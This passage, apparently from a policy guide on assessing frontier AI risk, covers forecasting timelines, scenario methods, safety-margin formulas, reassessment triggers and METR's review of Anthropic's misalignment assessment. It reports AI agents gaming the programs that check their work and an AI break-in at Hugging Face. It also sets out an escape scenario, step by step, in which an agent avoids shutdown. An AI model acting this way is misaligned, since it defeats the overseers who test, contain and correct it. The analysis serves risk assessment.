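The dates moved later in 2025 partly because progress was slower than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but the estimated speed-up of AI research from AI tools was well behind. The dates moved earlier in 2026 as METR's time horizons kept growing fast and coding agents became more useful. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts the pace by August at 70–90% of the scenario's.

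The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Lifland's median for that second milestone had been 2035 in January.

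Their main reason was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the model's runs that matched the new figure, the median date for replacing researchers became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

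A result that was so improbable under a model is evidence against the model, but also a reason to check the result. Outsiders can't fully check it because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report as proprietary. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Naam argues that the original scenario also greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that agents can do, and that the gap widened between June and October.

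These forecasts are hard for an assessor to use because a careful group moved its dates later by several years and then earlier by even more within twenty months. Any single date from the series would have misrepresented how uncertain the group was. In August, Lifland's 80% range for a related milestone, the automation of programming, ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### Forecasts made by AI

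ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from statistics such as share prices, and others from prediction platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, in an earlier round. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

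The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that these forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Dominus (2026) points out in *The copier line* that entrants receive the current market price on questions from prediction platforms, so a system could score well by staying close to it. None of the 527 human and AI entrants had reliably beaten that price by August. The research review *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that tests of parity have not yet ruled out leaked answers or chance.

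Scott Alexander, an enthusiast who co-wrote *AI 2027*, still put the best human forecasters slightly ahead that month in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He extended an earlier trend and added an allowance for the extra software that companies build around the models. He estimated a score of about 31 for the best AI systems, against 36 for the top professional forecasters, with parity about six months away. The software allowance was about nine months old, and several people in the field thought it was too small. A few leading superforecasters told Alexander they were no longer confident of beating the bots.

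In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which uses AI to forecast catastrophes. It started with four models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each week, every model searches the web, chooses its sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The project publishes the median of their probabilities.

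The table gives the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. Both rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The experts, from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a similar question.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
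| Experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

For 2050, Opus 5 forecast 1.5% and Astra forecast 7.5%, so choosing between the models changes the forecast more than choosing between Opus and the experts. The models' forecast of the risk by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%, if the best AI in March 2027 is assumed to be at the high end of their forecasts. Agreement between the models and the experts would be weak confirmation, because a model that searches the web may find the experts' published figures.

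### Why short-term skill is not enough

Forecasters build their track records on questions that are resolved within months, often with plenty of data and a clear base rate. There are no past catastrophes caused by AI from which to estimate a base rate, and a future one would depend on systems and laws that don't exist yet. Forecasters' skill may carry over to such questions, but their track records can't establish that it does.

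In the 2022 tournament, every correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later.

Waiting for the outcome would not settle the matter either. The experts gave a 98% chance that no AI catastrophe would occur by 2050, and the AI models gave 94%. If none occurs, that result would favour the experts by only 0.98/0.94, or 1.04 to 1. Distinguishing a 2% risk from a 6% risk would require observing the same situation a hundred times or more.

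Always predicting no change has the same flaw, but worse. This rule did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who followed it would give every catastrophe a probability of zero and have an excellent score until one occurred.

Smaller events give better evidence of forecasters' accuracy because forecasters can build a record on them. These include serious break-ins by AI agents, fraud losses and how soon models pass a particular biology test. If someone's forecasts for these are consistently too low, an assessor has a reason to distrust that person's low estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, but can't calculate the right estimate from those errors.

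### Wording the questions and reporting disagreement

Much of the apparent disagreement about AI risk comes from differences in what forecasters are asked. In the 2025 Delphi survey, experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10% if business continued as usual, while the expert panel's figure for 2030 is 0.3%. The two groups may disagree much less than these figures suggest, because they used different definitions of catastrophe. The Delphi survey counted a million deaths, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, while the panel's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

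A good question specifies the event, the threshold, the closing date and the source that will be used to decide the answer. These are possible rewordings of two common questions.

| Vague question | Question that someone can score |
|---|---|
| Will AI fully automate hacking? | By 31 December 2027, will AISI report that a model has taken over Zero Energy in at least half of its runs, with live defenders responding? |
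| Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2030? | Before 1 January 2031, will any single event with AI as its direct cause kill at least 1 million people? |

A forecasting question needs a source that will still be available when the answer is due. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped the category, which left the question without an answer. Forecasters can also misread the units. The same survey asked about annualised revenue, which is the current rate multiplied up to a full year, and some participants seem to have forecast the year's total instead. The survey's starting figure was also four months old, and the companies were growing several-fold a year.

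Before asking when AI will reach some ability, the assessor should test whether the best current models already have it, to avoid the mistake in the biology study. If an ability improves in jumps, it is better to ask for the chance at several dates than at one, because a single result on the closing day can decide the score, as it did for MATH. Participants should also be able to enter as wide a range as they like.

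Each figure in the report needs a date and a label identifying it as a median, an average or the most likely value. Several newspapers exaggerated how far the AI Futures Project's forecast had moved by comparing the most likely year it gave in 2025 with its later medians.

Averages can hide a split. If ten forecasters say 0.1% and ten say 20%, the average is about 10%, which none of them believes. The assessor should report both groups, with their sizes and reasons. The assessor should also report whether the forecasters drew on separate evidence, since if twenty people revised their dates after reading the same METR report, their revisions rest on one piece of evidence. Each group can then name the result in the coming year that would change its estimate most. If the low group names a successful attack on a defended network, for example, the assessor can add a question about such an attack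 to the next round and see whether the group changes its estimate if one occurs.

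## Writing scenarios for systems that do not exist yet

A scenario is a structured account of one plausible future and how it came about. Assessors use scenarios when they cannot list the possible outcomes, or when credible forecasts differ too widely for planning around the average to make sense. Forecasters can estimate the chance of an attack only after someone has thought of it. They also answer one question at a time, while a government has to plan for several changes at once, such as stronger models, free copies of those models and worse relations between the countries that build them.

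Scenarios can show whether a plan depends on something that may change. Suppose a government relies on AI companies to suspend the accounts of criminals who misuse their models. This works reasonably well if a few companies supply nearly everyone, but not if criminals can download equally good open-weight models. Officials can see that they need a second measure without knowing how likely either future is.

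Describing a scenario does not establish how likely it is. Slow progress does not have a 40% chance just because two of five scenarios describe it. Detail can also mislead, because each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true as described. A scenario that needs five independent developments, each with an even chance, has about a 3% chance of coming true.

### From 32 combinations to five

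Britain's Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios quickly in 2023 for the Bletchley Park summit, and consulted over 70 experts. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the results, and its June 2026 update sets out the method step by step.

The team began by looking for factors that were both important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. It chose five: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

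The team then checked each outcome against all the others and removed combinations that were implausible or inconsistent. A future in which AI barely improves but runs most of the economy, for example, would be hard to explain. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

The experts were choosing a useful set of scenarios rather than the most likely futures. The eight combinations that lost the vote had already passed the plausibility check, so the final five do not cover everything officials thought could happen.

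### What changed in June 2026

The update has six uncertainties because reviewers pointed out that how widely people use AI is a separate question from how many jobs it replaces. Six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, but the team does not describe another round of elimination. It rewrote the existing scenarios, merged two of them and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth. The table gives the new scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

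| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough. Slow Burn gets a 2 for access in an annex but a 3 in the narrative. The scores also measure change relative to the present, so even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

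The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows. AI beats experts at work that a computer can check, such as programming, where it completes tasks that take a person days. It remains weak at original ideas and open-ended work. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues until AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and completes some that take a person a month or longer. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, after AI research becomes automated.

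The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have equally capable AI but very different levels of harm. In Open Frontier, criminals can download models almost as good as the best, and attackers generally outpace defenders. An assessor who varied only capability between scenarios would miss this difference in harm.

The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for the scenarios because, it argues, calculation cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. It wants officials to prepare for every scenario, but they still have to choose which ones to spend time on. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability and used only the three faster scenarios. This was a reasonable way to test how the health service would cope with advanced AI, but it gave slow progress no weight, and the department did not have to state or defend a probability for it.

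### The OECD's four paths to 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths for AI progress that differ mainly in speed. The paper, written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses evidence up to October 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same four paths in its chapter on capabilities by 2030.

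Each path has a historical parallel. Progress stalls, as aircraft speeds did after 1960; slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did; continues, as computer chips did when they kept doubling in power; or accelerates, as the fall in DNA sequencing costs did. Each path also has projections of the length of software task that AI can complete in half of its attempts, which the table converts into hours of human work.

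| Path | AI in 2030 | Assumed growth in task length | Software tasks, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Needs detailed prompts and checking | Levels off at twice the 2025 length | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 48 hours |
| Progress continues | Does month-long professional projects under general direction | Doubles every seven months | 576 hours |
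| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over 730 hours |

The paper gives the middle two figures as 2 days and 24 days, but a "day" here means 24 hours of work, so 24 days is more than 14 working weeks.

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% acceleration "relatively arbitrary", and the result depends heavily on it. The accelerated future would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time, and in 2034 if each took 3% less.

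They assign no probabilities either. The experts they interviewed mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does cite estimates for one form of acceleration, in which AI makes as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. So forecasters can estimate probabilities for at least some parts of a scenario, even if their estimates differ.

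### Descriptions that late 2026 has overtaken

METR estimates that GPT-6 Astra, in autumn 2026, can complete tasks about 40 hours long with 50% success. The scenarios for 2030 give 4 hours if progress stalls and 48 hours if it slows. If task length went back to doubling every seven months, it would still reach 576 hours around the end of 2028, a year and a half early.

Astra is ahead of even the accelerating path. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, that path reaches about 9 hours by September 2026. Starting from METR's later and higher estimate for GPT-5, it reaches about 14 hours. Some of the gap may exist because METR changed its tasks, but a threefold difference is hard to explain by that change alone.

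The comparison is less dramatic at an 80% success rate. If progress had stalled, agents would manage tasks of about 50 minutes at that rate, but by April Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of about 4 hours. If GPT-5's 80% figure grew as fast as the slowed path assumes, it would reach about 9 hours by mid-2030, which is still longer than Mythos Preview managed. Agents also do much worse on OpenAI's real research work than on METR's tasks.

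These results show that AI has already passed the level at which it stalls in the OECD's first path. Progress could still stall, but it would now stall with systems that can finish some week-long tasks. An assessor who keeps this path should start it from current systems, because a government that planned for the 2025 plateau would be preparing for weaker AI than it already faces.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists things that most experts agreed AI could not do. One was solving mathematics and science problems that need novel insight. This no longer holds for mathematics, because by late 2026 an unreleased version of Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Another was independently carrying out projects that take several days, which AI can now do about half the time if the work is self-contained software. These mathematics and software results do not show that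 AI has overcome the other limits on the list, which include household robotics, highly reliable factual accuracy and equal performance in less-used languages.

Parts of the British scenarios were out of date within six months. In the slowest scenario, AI still struggles to produce novel insights in 2030, which is already wrong for mathematics. Its claim about open-ended work has held up better, since METR found that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were good enough to use. The fastest scenario, Take-Off, begins in 2029, but the AI Futures Project now gives a 35–65% chance of that level of ability before 2028, so such systems could arrive sooner than any of the scenarios assume.

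Events can also occur in a different combination from the one a scenario describes. Open Frontier is the scenario in which open-weight models are widely available and AI agents occasionally attack others after their operators lose control. A month after its publication, OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* is similarly right about some things and wrong about others. In its Plateau scenario, the models of 2026 still struggle with basic reasoning, whereas real systems now prove famous theorems. But it also describes agents learning to game the programs that check their work, much as METR found GPT-5.6 Sol doing.

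### Turning a story into something to assess

The scenario "AI escapes human control" is too vague to investigate. An assessor can make it specific enough by naming the ability it requires, the actor who uses that ability, how that use leads to harm, and the observations that would show the scenario is near.

One example is the uncontrolled agents in Open Frontier, which gather resources and avoid shutdown. The ability could be to keep running for a month on computers that the agent's developer does not control. The actor is an AI agent that a company uses for its own research and that acts without a person's instructions. The table breaks the route into steps and compares each with the evidence available in late 2026.

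| Step towards harm | Observation that would show it is near | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves its workspace and enters other people's systems | It does this in a test or in ordinary use, without instructions | Happened in the Hugging Face break-in |
| It obtains computing power for itself | In a sealed test, it acquires and uses machines outside its allowance | The break-in does not show this |
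| It survives an attempt to stop it | In the same test, it resumes work elsewhere after staff cut off its access | The break-in does not show this; people stopped the intrusion |
| It disrupts a service that many people need | It disables a simulated service despite a live team of defenders | Astra took over the Zero Energy network, but nobody was defending it |

Laying out the route in steps like this lets an assessor say that one step has happened and that evidence for the other three is missing or incomplete. This is more useful than calling the whole scenario science fiction or imminent, and it shows which tests to run next.

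A good warning sign can be observed before the harm occurs and could count for or against the scenario. "More reports of AI incidents" is a poor choice because reports may rise when people start looking for incidents. If capable agents with good tools and a large budget repeatedly fail to resume work after losing access, the assessor has some evidence that the scenario is not near for those agents, but the absence of a warning is not reassuring if nobody has run the test.

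A scenario depends as much on who acts as on what the agent can do. If a criminal group deliberately released the agent, the agent would not need a tendency to escape, and the group could pay for the computers it runs on. The assessor would then need a separate table, with observations about criminals' access to models and money.

### Joining imagined cases to estimates

Decision-makers cannot use a list of scenarios without numbers to compare a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes adding estimates of probability and cost. The model is terrorism insurance in the United States, where a federal programme asks insurers to estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. One case specifies a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, the wind speed and the area of contamination. Insurers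 must estimate the property damage, lost business and injured workers' claims.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into events that have happened, events that someone has imagined and events that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts who rely only on past experience count only the first group. In the proposed process, one team writes detailed cases, which moves events from the third group to the second. Underwriters, the people who price insurance, then estimate how often each event would occur and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats.

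The two teams should work independently, so that nobody judges the likelihood of a scenario they wrote. Each scenario should also include its causes and possible countermeasures. The researchers expect this detail to curb both alarm and complacency, since an underwriter can give little weight to a scenario that depends on implausible steps.

In the simplest version of the model, the total loss over a period of length t is:

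X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that period, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss. The figures below are invented.

| Event | Status | Events per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud against a large company | Observed | 1 | $5 million | $5 million |
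| An AI-run attack closes a group of hospitals | Imagined | 0.2 | $50 million | $10 million |
| An uncontrolled agent disrupts a cloud provider | Imagined | 0.02 | $2 billion | $40 million |
| An AI-run attack cuts a region's power for weeks | Imagined | 0.001 | $100 billion | $100 million |

An analyst who counted only the observed event would expect losses of $5 million a year. Including the imagined events raises the total to $155 million, almost two-thirds of which comes from the rarest one. The total falls to $65 million if that event is ten times less likely than the underwriters think, and exceeds $1 billion if it is ten times more likely. The analyst should therefore report a range and clearly mark the weakest estimate.

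The insurance precedent supports only half of the proposal. In the Atlanta case, insurers are told to assume that an attack has happened, and they estimate the resulting losses. They do not estimate the attack's probability, which is the harder problem for AI. Underwriters may be no better at that than the forecasters who misjudged AI's progress in biology. The proposal may help mainly by making people write down why they consider an event rare, so that others can challenge the reason when new evidence arrives.

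The sum also leaves out everything that nobody has imagined. If the estimates for the listed events are right, the total is too low.

### Whether hypothetical systems belong in an assessment

The best-known argument for treating AI like earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects on society to unfold over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its probability is above zero, and regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative risk they discuss.

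One objection to scenarios is that they draw attention away from present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, inequality, surveillance and the loss of particular jobs matter far more than catastrophes. The international report gives the objection some support, since its 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy but included four scenarios for 2030.

The best reply is that scenarios can also show how present harms might grow. In Slow Burn, the scenario where AI is least capable and least used, hostile states send agents to persuade voters online and many young people depend on AI companions, neither of which requires a superhuman system. This reply answers the objection to the method, but not the one about priorities. If a team has to cut a chapter on documented discrimination to make room for the Take-Off scenario, it should tell readers and say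 who else is covering the subject.

Critics also object that nobody can test a scenario. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of every scenario in its set, so almost no outcome could prove the set wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy.

But assessors can test the parts of a scenario. The OECD's figure for stalled progress proved wrong within a year of its evidence cut-off, and assessors can test whether an agent resumes work after losing access. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that further research may settle whether a speculative risk is real, which is a reason for assessors to study it. The objection still applies to the probability of the whole chain, because testing the steps separately cannot show how often they would all happen together.

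The third objection is that scenarios lead to bad policy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies, out of fear of superintelligence, would concentrate power and make society less resilient. The way officials write scenarios can encourage such overreaction. To give policies a hard test, GO-Science left largely benign futures out of its five 2023 scenarios and assumed that the UK government would take no new action. A minister who took the scenarios as a forecast would have seen serious trouble in all five.

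Comparing scenarios, however, can expose the policy mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Restricting AI to a few companies looks attractive in Open Frontier, where criminals can download strong models, but in Transformation Economy it would entrench the two American companies that already dominate the market. Helping hospitals and power companies recover quickly from cyberattacks, the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would be useful in all five scenarios.

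The two sides have since moved closer together. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. That November, they and members of the *AI 2027* team published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that governments should get better at tracking AI development.

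Evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. The Government Office for Science reports that only about one in four British firms use AI, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms do so. Slow adoption gives workers and regulators more time to adjust, but it did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a developer's own test. An assessor who expects slow adoption therefore has good reason to spend less time on sudden mass unemployment, but still needs a scenario for agents inside AI companies.

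## Setting a safety margin, an expiry date and triggers for reassessment

People keep using an assessment for months after evidence collection ends. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out of its pilot with four companies, gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March 2026. Someone reading the report in October cannot tell from those dates whether the findings still hold.

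An assessor can keep a safety margin, a distance between the measured result and the level considered dangerous, to allow for errors in the test and for progress after it. The size of the margin and the speed of progress determine an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on the finding without new tests. Certain events, called triggers, should make the finding expire sooner.

### Calculating how long a finding lasts

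Suppose a government wants stronger safeguards once AI agents can complete software tasks of 160 hours, about a month of one person's work, in half of their attempts. The threshold is only an illustration. The time until agents reach it is:

months = d × log₂(T / (H × u))

T is the threshold, H is the measured time horizon and d is the doubling time in months. The allowance u raises the measured level to cover weak testing and later gains from better tools and prompts. The logarithm gives the number of doublings left before the threshold.

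METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. With u = 2, the assessor treats it as 24 hours. The threshold is 6.7 times that, or 2.7 doublings away. Counting from February 2026, agents would reach it in about 19 months (September 2027) if the horizon doubles every seven months, and in about 8 months (October 2026) if it doubles every three.

| Measured horizon (H) | Allowance (u) | Months at a seven-month doubling | Months at a three-month doubling |
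|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 | 26 | 11 |
| 12 hours | 2 | 19 | 8 |
| 12 hours | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| 5 hours | 2 | 28 | 12 |
| 66 hours | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each doubling of u brings the date forward by one doubling time. The last two rows use the ends of METR's error range for Opus 4.6, and their dates are further apart than those for any two sensible choices of u. If the true horizon was 66 hours, the finding was of almost no use when the assessor wrote it.

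An allowance of 2 may also be too small. The larger token budget in AISI's hacking tests lengthened the best models' horizon sevenfold, so an assessor who had tested only with the small budget would have needed a u of about 7 to account for the budget alone.

New measurements move the date. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026, which, with the same allowance, leaves one doubling before the threshold. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach the threshold around the start of 2027. Even with a doubling time of seven months, they would reach it in April 2027, five months earlier than the February calculation for that slower trend.

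The finding should expire well before the date the formula gives, because people need time to retest and to put safeguards in place. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report came out 14 and 16 weeks after the date the report covers. If testing, review and new safeguards take four months altogether, a finding that the formula gives eight months on the faster trend should expire after four.

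### When the formula fails

The formula assumes steady exponential growth. If time horizons began to grow 1.9 times as fast, as capability scores at Anthropic did, a finding meant to last 19 months would last 10. A gradual acceleration matters less over such a short period. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the finding would still last about 17.5 months.

The calculation also needs a measured level that is above zero and below the test's ceiling. Before GPT-6 Astra, the success rate on the Zero Energy network was zero, which stays zero however many times it is doubled. If a model solves nearly every task, its horizon is unknown, so H is only a minimum and the calculated date is the latest plausible one. In either case, the assessor should calculate with an easier or harder test, or give no date.

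A further assumption is that danger depends on a single ability. The formula omits how a model tends to behave, how many people use it and whether someone has switched off its filters. Any of these can change overnight while the horizon stays at 12 hours. If H comes from public models, the calculation also starts too low when a company is already using a stronger one.

When H × u is larger than T, the result is negative. The measured level may still be below the threshold, but no safety margin remains, so the assessor has no basis for calling the system safe for any length of time.

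### What the EU code asks for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns much of this reasoning into commitments for the companies that sign. For each major risk, a developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current one, so the developer always has a next tier to watch for.

The developer then estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. The developer must state the estimate's assumptions and uncertainties. It could meet this requirement by applying the formula above with several doubling times.

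When the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that takes three kinds of uncertainty into account:

- **The source of the risk**, for example because the model may become more capable after the assessment.
- **The assessment**, for example because testers did not bring out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have been wrong before.
- **The safeguards**, which people or the model itself may get around.

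The first two correspond roughly to u. The mention of past accuracy is useful because it gives a developer a reason to widen its margin if its forecasts have repeatedly been too low. The code does not specify the size of the margin beyond "appropriate for the systemic risk". The hypothetical model Heron's range of scores straddles the danger level, so a margin for weak testing would put it in the dangerous tier.

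Before release, the developer sends the European AI Office a Model Report. It explains why the risks are acceptable, describes the safety margin and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. These conditions are in effect triggers for reassessment. The report also outlines how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

The developer must update the report if something materially undermines its reasoning. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as further training, new tools, more inference compute, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, and evidence that the original tests were poor. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, based on measures such as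 time, training compute or number of users.

A developer must also update the reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or a more capable one will take its place among them within a month. Regardless of this schedule, a new model needs its own report before release. The developer also reviews its whole framework at least once a year, looking 12 months ahead.

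The AI Office sees the forecasts and margins with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public gets summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so an outside researcher may never learn which doubling time a company used.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A developer has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed, which the code calls a safe reference model. It can skip the six-month update if the new model qualifies for every risk identified. It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report or give outside evaluators free access to study the risk in question. It must still explain to the AI Office how both models meet the criteria. One criterion is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of the relevant abilities.

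This is a sensible way to save work for a company with dozens of small variants. If the reference model could not help anyone build a weapon, a model that knows no more about weapons cannot either. But a finding that one model is safe because it is weak does not show whether stronger models are safe.

Two models that both solve 98% of an easy test may perform very differently on a hard one. Ability benchmarks also do not measure how a model behaves, which a little fine-tuning can change, as it did when researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code. Similar scores would therefore be poor evidence that two models with different training are equally trustworthy.

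Small capability gains can also add up unnoticed if a developer compares each new model only with its immediate predecessor. If each model is 5% more capable than the last, a difference within the test's margin of error, the total increase after ten models is 63%. Comparing each new model with the last fully assessed model prevents the developer from missing this increase.

Finally, the safety assessment of the reference model may be out of date. If researchers find a way to bring out twice as much ability from the reference model, the new model is still similar to it, but neither is known to be safe.

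### Compute, time and early-warning scores

Companies' early frameworks based many of their triggers on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold rise, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

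If the largest training runs use four to five times as much compute each year and training methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year. At that rate, it doubles in about 3 months, quadruples in 6 to 7 and rises sixfold in 8 to 9. A company that kept up with this trend would therefore have met Anthropic's two conditions at about the same time.

Training compute alone would be a poor trigger for reassessment today. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. Effective compute should in principle capture better training methods, but it has to be estimated, and it misses new tools that customers connect after release.

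Anthropic's 2026 policy replaced the fourfold rule with Risk Reports every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when the company determines a model is significantly riskier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that large advances in capability need approval from senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

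A six-month deadline for reassessment is hard to evade, and outsiders can see whether a company has met it. But AI now advances more in six months than it used to. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow by about 80% in six months; if they double every 3.6 months, they more than triple. A "significantly riskier" trigger could prompt reassessment after a jump within the six months, but it relies on the company's own judgement of when one has occurred.

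An early-warning score is a level set below the real threshold, so that a developer has time to act before a model gets there. Google DeepMind uses such alert levels. The formula above also shows how low to set one. If a developer tests every m months, the alert level should be no higher than:

alert level = T / (u × 2^(m/d))

With the 160-hour threshold, u = 2 and tests every six months, the trigger is 44 hours if the doubling time is seven months and 20 hours if it is three months. GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours, would have fallen just short of the first trigger but set off the second.

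Developers sometimes act on such warnings. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of Astra's development after internal tests showed significant progress in programming and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that Astra had crossed the company's "critical" threshold.

An alert stops giving warning once the test it is tied to becomes too easy. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached that point, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also changed two of its thresholds between its February and August reports, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing the two reports' verdicts has to check first that they refer to the same threshold.

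An assessor does best to combine the three kinds of trigger and act on whichever comes first, because each covers something the others miss.

### METR's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low". In October, three METR researchers examined that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They found its safeguards and alignment training much less persuasive.

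Jurkovic and colleagues found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. They doubted its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The researchers made minor changes after hearing from the company, and say that none affected their conclusions.

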